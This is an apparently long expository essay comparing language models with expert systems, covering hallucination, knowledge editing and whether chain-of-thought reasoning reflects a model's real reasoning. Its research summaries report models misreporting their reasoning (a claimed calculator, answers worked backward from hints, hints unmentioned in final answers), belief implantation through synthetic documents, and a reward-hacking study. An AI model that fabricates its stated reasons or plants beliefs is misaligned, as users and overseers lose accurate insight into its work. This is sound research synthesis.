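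The collection also includes questions with false premises. CO-OP caught questions of this kind by finding an empty set in its database. A language model has no such set to check, so it must have learned that the thing asked about doesn't exist, or that it has no information about that thing, and must give this more weight than the question's premise that the thing exists.

Among 20 leading models of the time, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. A likely reason follows from the argument about grading. Developers usually train reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check. Every such problem has an answer, so models get little reward for recognizing an unsolvable one. Gemini 4 Carbon also guessed more at the higher of the two effort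 settings in the table above, though one pair of figures is weak evidence.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models often register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. If that is right, part of the trouble is how the models have learned to act when they are uncertain, and further training ought to help. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Their figures are probably out of date because hallucination rates have changed so much since then, but the effect of reasoning may still hold.

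### A learned substitute for "not found"

Some models have acquired a rough equivalent of the failed lookup. In the study that traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. They had invented the name, and the model replied that it couldn't tell. They found a group of features that promoted declining to answer and were active by default when a user asked a question. When the name was familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people suppressed this default and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers switched on those features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport for him too.

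This arrangement works much like MYCIN's list of organisms and has the same weakness. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he had not written. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model did not know the titles of his papers. MYCIN failed on cholera in the same way, although anyone could print its list.

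Rephrasing a question can also reveal gaps that its first wording hid, as it did with LADDER, the naval database system that rejected a question when someone swapped the two names in it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar fault in GPT-4, which could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time. In a knowledge base, one entry and one rule would answer both questions. GPT-4 had learned the fact in one direction because its training text mostly mentions such parents in passages about their famous children. Newer models may have learned these particular pairs, but there is no list of the other facts that models know in only one direction.

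Brittleness has shrunk a great deal, and in one respect it has gone. Current models don't break down because a user capitalizes "Gas Station" or names an unlisted organism, and few if any leading models would leave a cholera patient's diarrhea untreated. The brittleness that remains is harder to see. LADDER rejected questions it couldn't handle, while GPT-4 could give a wrong name in the same tone as a right one. When Claude Fable 5.2 answers one of Artificial Analysis' difficult questions rather than declining, its answer is false about one time in eight. A user who has checked the first few answers and found them right has good reason to trust the next one, but can't tell from its wording whether it is false.

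## Correcting what a language model has learned, 2019 to 2026

The privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a false date of birth for him. According to a legal complaint reported by Fortune (2024), OpenAI replied that this was impossible and did not disclose where the false date came from. If the date had been stored in a database, a clerk could have found the entry, corrected it and rerun the query to check.

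European law lets people demand such corrections. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* describes a later complaint, made after ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. ChatGPT mixed this claim with true details, such as the name of his home town. OpenAI has since updated the model, but Noyb, the group behind both complaints, still accused the company of breaching its duty to keep personal data accurate.

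Experiments with BERT in 2019 suggested that language models might be knowledge bases. If so, it should be possible to correct one fact in a model and leave the rest alone. In knowledge editing, researchers try to do this by changing a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact.

### Finding a fact and changing it

The best-known early method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their main subject was GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and one of their examples was the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They ran the model three times:

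1. In a normal run, they recorded all the model's internal states.
2. In a corrupted run, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", so the model usually lost the answer.
3. In a restored run, they kept the noise but put back a single internal state from the normal run, to see how much of the answer returned.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the layer's feed-forward module, the part that processes each token separately.

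Meng and colleagues treated one matrix of weights in this module, W, as a lookup table. When a vector k that represents the Space Needle comes in, the product Wk comes out, and it carries what the model recalls about the tower. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a vector k\* for the subject and a vector v\* for the new fact. It gets k\* by averaging the module's internal values over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It finds v\* by searching for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. The new matrix is

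Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the lookup now returns the new fact. C summarizes the vectors from a sample of Wikipedia text and shapes the change to disturb other lookups as little as possible.

On 7,500 made-up facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96% of cases when the question was rephrased. It also mostly left answers about similar subjects unchanged. The original answer was more likely than the new one for 75% of those subjects after the edit, compared with 78% before it and 40% after ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of one layer.

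This looked like the old kind of repair, but Meng and colleagues reported limits. ROME edits a fact in one direction only, so the reverse statement, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", would need its own edit. A model may also invent details to fit the new fact. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

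A successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer, either, since changing one layer may correct the output even when the fact is stored in another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that such an experiment doesn't show whether editing that layer was necessary, or even whether it was the best layer to edit.

### What should follow from one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing one fact also updated related facts. One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Several other answers should then change, and others should stay the same. The table shows ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 XL for each kind of question.

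| Kind of question | Example after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 26.5% |
| Next step from the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.9% |
| Next step from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 37.7% |
| Fact that should not change | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

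These scores include only edits that had successfully changed the fact itself and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Edited models were at least 87% accurate in every setting when a question used another name for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson. Results were less predictable when the question tested whether a model still named Prince's real sister, but the benchmark had only about one such question for every two edits.

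A program without truth maintenance may keep its old conclusions after a correction, but the edited models often lost the old conclusions without producing the correct new ones. In a sample of ROME's failures on LLaMA, a model from Meta, the old answer survived in only about a fifth of cases. The model gave no answer in 45% of cases, and in the rest it produced a wrong name or unrelated text.

Cohen and colleagues needed a knowledge base to decide what should follow from each edit. They took their facts from Wikidata and wrote logical rules by hand for the 54 relations they used. The models they tested are old now, but *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports that editing methods are still much better at changing a fact than at changing the facts connected to it.

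### Realistic tests

By 2025, papers on knowledge editing commonly reported success rates above 95% for the edited fact itself. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed that much of this success came from the scoring. They built a test from 19,249 ordinary questions, edited models to correct the ones they had got wrong, and asked again. These are the results for six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat:

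| Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, realistic scoring | 1,000 successive edits, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100% | 61% | 53% |
| ROME | 96% | 59% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 93% | 55% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94% | 33% | 0% |
| WISE | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| GRACE | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Average | 97% | 38% | 12% |

The usual scoring method helped the model in ways no user could. In a practice called teacher forcing, the test replaced each token the model produced with the correct one before the model produced the next, so one mistake could not lead to another. The test also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let an edited model stop by itself, it often went on to repeat itself or add something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the target answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April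 2nd". In a controlled test on Llama-3-8b, letting the model stop by itself, with no other change, lowered ROME's score from 95% to 48%.

Making many edits in succession is the more serious problem, because anyone who maintains a model will need thousands. Across three models, the average success rate after 1,000 edits was about 9%, and the models kept their original answers to only about 21% of unrelated questions. New edits also disrupted earlier ones. By comparison, Digital's staff revised XCON's rules constantly, and the program still worked.

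Part of the failure came from how researchers had applied the methods. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that earlier studies had trained a model on one fact until it was learned, then moved on to the next. Ordinary training goes through the whole set repeatedly in small batches, and using that procedure made fine-tuning one of the best editing methods. Researchers have been slow to adopt better scoring. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) still measures the success of its edits with teacher forcing.

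Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation of why small edits do so much damage. A model's internal states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit moves the states by an amount c in direction k, its relative effect is

R = √n · |c| / σ

where σ/√n is the typical size of the model's normal variation in that direction, measured over n inputs. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, σ ranges from about 4,900 down to about 0.00004. The same small push is therefore more than 100 million times larger, relative to what is normal, in the weakest direction than in the strongest.

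Ren and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. A large distortion may not matter if the model hardly uses the distorted direction. In their tests, larger distortions were correlated with worse results for ROME (the rank correlation with success on the edited facts was −0.86), but not reliably for AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge.

Models that reason before answering are even harder to edit. Ren and colleagues found that such a model, once edited, could begin with the new answer but then return to the old one in its written reasoning, or make up an explanation that fitted neither. *CRANE* (2026) reports a similar problem in reasoning models that handle images as well as text. Methods that changed the weights enough for a fact to generalize also destroyed the format of the model's reasoning, while with gentler methods the fact did not generalize.

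### Teaching a fact with 40,000 documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a method closer to a model's original training than repeating a single sentence. To teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they first described a world in which this was true. Another language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including textbooks, news articles and academic papers. The researchers mixed these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

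They taught 24 false facts in this way, one at a time, and compared the method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive instructions in the prompt. Besides asking the model for the temperature, they had it write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against it over four turns of conversation.

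AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Instructions in the prompt worked until somebody challenged the model. The facts taught through synthetic documents mostly survived, even when the model reasoned for longer. A reasoning model trained in the same way noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

The method was much less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a knowledge base, this contradiction would appear as two entries with different laws of gravity, which someone could at least find.

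Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training. A user would not learn that these were false by questioning the model or by inspecting it this way.

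The documents' apparent reliability made almost no difference. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all produced about the same level of belief. Consistency between the documents and clear repetition of the claim, however, mattered a great deal. A developer can correct a mistake this way, but a large number of consistent documents could teach one just as well.

These results are the best evidence that a model can learn a new fact and also use it. But the experiments implanted falsehoods instead of repairing real errors. A true correction should be easier to learn because it fits better with everything else the model has learned, but earlier experiments by Peter Hase and others found it easier to insert falsehoods than to correct mistakes.

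Since then, developers and researchers have tried to teach models values as well as facts in this way, with less certain results. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 56,000 documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behavior. The researchers hoped that a model with this belief would not become more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack, but it did. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists several projects that instead mix such documents into earlier stages of training.

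### What would a rational change of belief be?

Even with a perfect editing method, researchers would still need to define a successful edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that researchers have taken on belief revision, the old and unsolved philosophical problem of which other beliefs someone should change after learning something new.

Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The new fact doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Or suppose somebody edits a model to put the Space Needle in London. The model receives no source or context, so nothing indicates whether engineers moved the tower or whoever requested the edit made a mistake. A person would want to know which before changing other beliefs.

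Symbolic programs avoided much of this difficulty because they could answer "unknown" after withdrawing a fact and its consequences. With a language model, an evaluator has to decide how probable each possible answer should now be.

Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has beliefs to revise. The model might be like a database, in which case its developers are responsible for keeping it consistent. It might be more like a simulator of the many people whose writing it learned from, and then an edit might change what it writes in one person's voice but not in another's. Its confidence is also ambiguous, because it can express 80% confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure" with a probability of 1. An edit might change one without changing the other.

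To get a precise standard, they built a small artificial world from Wikidata, in which some facts made others more likely. For instance, where people had studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of text about this world, and it memorized over 90% of the 100,000 true facts. They then compared its answers after an edit with those of an ideal reasoner that followed the rules of probability:

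P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school), summed over all possible schools

If 60% of a school's graduates were politicians and new evidence made it 95% certain that someone had studied there, that school alone would contribute 0.57 to the probability that they were a politician. In one test, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but did not change the occupation.

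Across all the edits that should have changed such a related answer, the model gave the new answer 1% of the time. It also failed at simpler logic. After learning the sentence about Coates's school, it did not accept the statement that this sentence "is true". Such a small model lacks abilities that larger ones have, and Hase and colleagues say a larger one might do better. But they see no reason to expect a few steps of training on one sentence to make a model revise rationally, because predicting text from a fixed collection never required it to revise anything.

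Models do somewhat better with evidence they receive during a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models at first updated their beliefs about a game roughly as probability theory requires, but less so as the game went on. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments in which models broke a basic condition of rational updating, which is that your current belief should equal the average of the beliefs you might hold after seeing new evidence.

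### Retraining or looking it up

Developers can also retrain a model on newer or corrected text. This avoids the damage done by thousands of separate edits, but it is a slow way to correct a single fact, such as a date of birth, and doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the correction. Slocum and colleagues found that a model typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before it adopted a new claim, so one corrected web page would probably have had little effect.

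Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When someone asks a question, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. Cohen and colleagues tried the simplest version, stating the new fact before the question in a sentence that began "Imagine that". On LLaMA, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points on the related facts.

Ren and colleagues compared weight editing with a retrieval method called SCR. These are their results for a reasoning model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, after a series of edits:

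| | Edited fact | Same fact, rephrased | Unrelated facts | Consequences of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3% | 3% | 15.5% | 4% |
| ROME | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90% | 90% | 15.5% | 45% |

Retrieval did best on every measure and did not make the model worse on unrelated facts, though the model knew little about those to begin with. It was also quicker to update, since adding a fact only meant storing some text. But answering is slower with retrieval, because every question requires a search and a longer prompt, whereas an edited model answers as fast as before.

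Retrieval restores much of what made a knowledge base easy to correct. The retrieved text is stored in a known place, where a user can read it and a maintainer can replace it. If a page gives the wrong birthday for Schrems, somebody can correct it, and the next person to ask may get the right date without any change to the model.

The page has to be right, however, and the model has to use it. When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow a false passage or repeat a false answer from training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects measurements that seem to disagree. In a 2021 study, models kept the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in the passage. In a 2024 study, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and coherent. The quality of the writing therefore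 seems to strongly affect whether a model follows a passage, although it is poor evidence of whether the passage is true.

Newer models still have this problem. *Three Regimes* also cites a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when it also received a highly plausible passage that conflicted with that knowledge. Adding retrieval to correct a model's errors can therefore introduce new ones on questions the model would have answered correctly by itself.

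Telling models to trust the passage, or to trust their memory, would fix one kind of error and worsen the other. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) says that most existing remedies favor one source too heavily. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) reports some progress from training a model on debates about conflicting evidence, which made it better at resisting misleading passages.

Editing can make a model worse at judging when to rely on a retrieved document and when to rely on its memory. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a Qwen model and then tested it on unedited facts. With the gentlest editing method, the model's score on a general knowledge test did not change, but it became worse at this judgment. Among the quarter of these decisions in which an edited model was most confident, the error rate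 rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. A developer who used editing for some corrections and retrieval for others could therefore make the retrieval-based corrections less reliable, and the usual tests would not detect the problem.

### Compared with a knowledge base

| | Hand-built knowledge base | Editing the weights | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating an error | Trace the answer to an entry | Experiments point to layers, not to an entry | Read the passages, though the model may have answered from memory |
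| Changing it | Edit a line | Compute new weights, at some risk to other facts | Replace a document |
| Carrying the change through | The engine can derive the consequences again | Usually fails | Works for some consequences |
| Detecting contradictions | Software can compare entries | There is no list of statements to compare | Software can compare passages, but not with everything in the weights |
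| Labor | Experts and engineers write every entry | Little for each edit, much more for testing | People maintain documents in ordinary language |

The knowledge base has the advantage on the first four points, but only when the error is in an entry that somebody has written down. MYCIN, for instance, had no entry for the fact about teeth that justified its tetracycline rule. A language model has learned many such background facts, and with retrieval it can often combine them with a corrected document. However, a 45% score on consequences is far below what an inference engine would achieve with the right rules.

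Language models have improved on earlier systems most by reducing labor. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate the documents for one fact, not counting training, while Project Halo spent about $10,000 per textbook page. A page contains many facts, so the difference per fact is smaller, but few people could have afforded to correct a knowledge base the size of a language model by hand.

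Editing a language model mostly reduces the work of entering a correction, since a person still has to establish the right fact, such as someone's date of birth. Checking the result may take more work than it did in a knowledge-based system. A knowledge engineer could read the changed line and rerun a few cases, but an edit to a model's weights can affect any answer, including answers about facts that nobody thought to test.

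## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones, 2022 to 2026

Someone who doubts a language model's answer can ask for its reasons. When users asked MYCIN for its reasons, it answered from its history tree, a record it kept while applying its rules. A language model keeps no such record and produces its explanations the same way it produces its answers, by predicting text.

A chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer, is somewhat closer to a record of how the model reached that answer, though only a partial one. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that models did better at arithmetic and other reasoning tasks when the prompt included worked examples, and developers now train many models to write such steps before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so if it is asked for the capital of the state that contains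 Dallas, writing "Dallas is in Texas" can help it produce "Austin". But the model computes every token through layers of arithmetic that never appear in the text, and it may have arrived at "Austin" before it wrote anything.

Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them this way. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

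### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced a simple sum. The model answered "95" when they asked it to add 36 and 59. Two sets of features had worked on the problem in parallel:

- One set estimated the size of the answer. It treated the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and got a result near 92.
- The other set worked out the last digit. It had in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

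The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it is a good reason to believe the answer is 95, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that the model had used it.

They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Training adjusted its weights until it got sums right, by whatever method worked. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, written by people who carried the 1.

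That explanation came after the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues also found chains of thought, written before the answer, that misreported the model's work. In one case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers saw no evidence of any calculation. When it needed the square root of 0.64, however, it did work out the square root of 64, as it wrote.

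The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem again and said that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backward from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. To a reader, 4 would have looked like the result of the calculation, although the model had chosen the cosine to produce it. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's working changed to arrive at that one.

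### Testing with hints

Tracing a model's internal steps takes a lot of work and often fails. A cheaper test needs only the model's text:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, assume that the hint caused the switch.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

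*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the hints. Those models came before the ones trained specifically to reason at length, so it was possible that the newer models would give their real reasons more often.

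Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of the newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to questions from two exam-style sets, MMLU and the harder GPQA. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. Further training that rewarded right answers made the models slightly more faithful at first, but the improvement soon leveled off.

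Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer chosen at random, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. By this measure, Seed-1.6-Flash was faithful in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. The number of parameters a model used made little difference.

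Young also scored the same reasoning in a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and having three other models vote on the cases where the search found none. These are the results for five types of hint:

| The hint | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, according to the phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
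| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this from the answer key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint shows how much the measurement of faithfulness depends on its definition. The phrase search counted reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the professor's belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on that belief. If a model mentioned the professor but then gave a seemingly independent argument for the professor's wrong answer, its reasoning would pass the phrase search but fail Claude Sonnet 4's test.

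DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader definition. The comparison between types of hint is probably more reliable than any of the percentages. Models more often acknowledged using a stolen answer key than deferring to a professor or to their own earlier choice, perhaps because training encourages them to point out misconduct. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

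The final answer users see may be less informative than the full reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but about 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. A short answer has little room for such details, but a person who reads only the answer doesn't learn what influenced it.

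### What a hint test can miss

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs models to avoid two kinds of unfaithfulness: writing something that played no part in their reasoning, and leaving out something that did. Hint tests check for the second kind, so they would not have caught the imaginary calculator, which is an example of the first.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead of the question. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), their methods included inserting mistakes into a chain of thought, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with filler. If somebody changes "Dallas is in Texas" to "Dallas is in Oklahoma" and the model then answers "Oklahoma City", the written step evidently affected the answer. If the model still answers "Austin", it may have ignored the step, or it may have corrected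 the mistake without saying so. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain might be either real step-by-step reasoning or a story that fits an answer already chosen, so reading an unaltered chain can't show whether the model relied on it.

All these tests are substitutes for comparing a language model's explanation with its actual reasoning. An engineer could check MYCIN's explanation against the rules it had applied, but nobody can do the same for a language model because, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes, there is no established account of its underlying reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries to get closer to such an account by tracking how ideas develop in the model's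 internal states and in its visible text, on the hypothesis that they develop differently when the reasoning is unfaithful.

### When the model has to write its steps down

Hint tests may also understate how often a model's stated reasons are its real ones, because the hints are so easy to use. A model can use "the answer is C" while computing a single token, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. But if a problem requires several dependent steps and the model can't do them all at once, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

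METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, then gave the models clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, whereas it might have guessed the answers to the multiple-choice questions in earlier work. A model that answered correctly had therefore almost certainly used the clue.

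The 131 clues ranged from trivial to fairly hard. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of dummy Latin text plus 4,002. METR measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything, and so identified the clues for which the model needed a chain of thought. In 21,272 runs with those clues, only three chains of thought were plausibly unfaithful.

This result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model that writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23, counts as faithful because it shows all the arithmetic. The chains of thought were reliable about the calculation, but even when the clue was complex, they often failed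 a stricter definition that required the model to acknowledge the clue.

A chain of thought can sometimes be enough to reveal that a model took a shortcut. METR gave a second model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the first model had really solved the problem. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that hadn't. It did almost as well when the clues were trivial, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. But METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and a reader outside an experiment seldom knows what kind of shortcut to look for.

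The two sets of experiments suggest that a chain of thought is most informative when the model could not have reached the answer without it. On easier questions, some of the written reasoning may not contribute to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that chains of thought may be less faithful in larger models, which can presumably do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. As that happens, METR's reassuring result applies to fewer problems.

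### Training a model to describe itself

Models may learn to explain themselves by imitating people, but developers could instead train them on correct descriptions of what they do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They ran the model on multiple-choice questions with and without hints such as "Hint: B" to see whether the hint changed each answer, and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to report these results and tested it on new questions.

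The trained copy of Qwen gave an exactly correct report 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size with the same training, described Qwen correctly only 58.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen's reports were exactly correct 8.9% of the time. It reported an effect from the hint in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed.

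Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but a related experiment suggests that being similar to the model being described matters more than being that same model. When they trained models to describe what the features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, the closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did no better, even when the researchers first helped it match its internal states to those of Llama-3.1-8B, and it did considerably worse without that help.

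The method's output is close to an expert system's trace, because it reports what influenced an answer and experiments can check the report. But the trained copy describes the model as it was before this training, and it answers only the narrow kinds of question it was trained on. Li and colleagues say people should always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

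*Position* (2026) proposes the broader aim of training models so that their behavior matches the reasons they give. If a model's explanation cites a patient's fever as the deciding reason for a diagnosis, removing the fever from the case should change the diagnosis. Training can achieve this by correcting the explanation or by changing how the model makes diagnoses. The second approach partly resembles XPLAIN, which generated its program from the same facts it later cited as reasons. It could also make a model act consistently on a bad reason.

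### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

The early literature on expert systems had little evidence on whether explanations made users better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more trusting. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with a language model in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance examination, and the participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people.

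| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

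In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers equally often with a chain of thought and with no explanation. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the two-sided one lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of four or seven points could easily be due to chance. None of the explanations seems to have helped very much, since even the best groups judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

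The last column shows how well participants thought each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided argument, which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written after the fact. The chain of thought was rated lowest, even though it was the only text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to its answer. Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't, but their judgments were less accurate when they found it helpful (56% right, compared with 67%).

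Palod and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions. Showing sources, or leaving inconsistencies visible, made them rely less on the wrong ones. In Sharma and colleagues (2024), participants trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones, unless they could compare the two.

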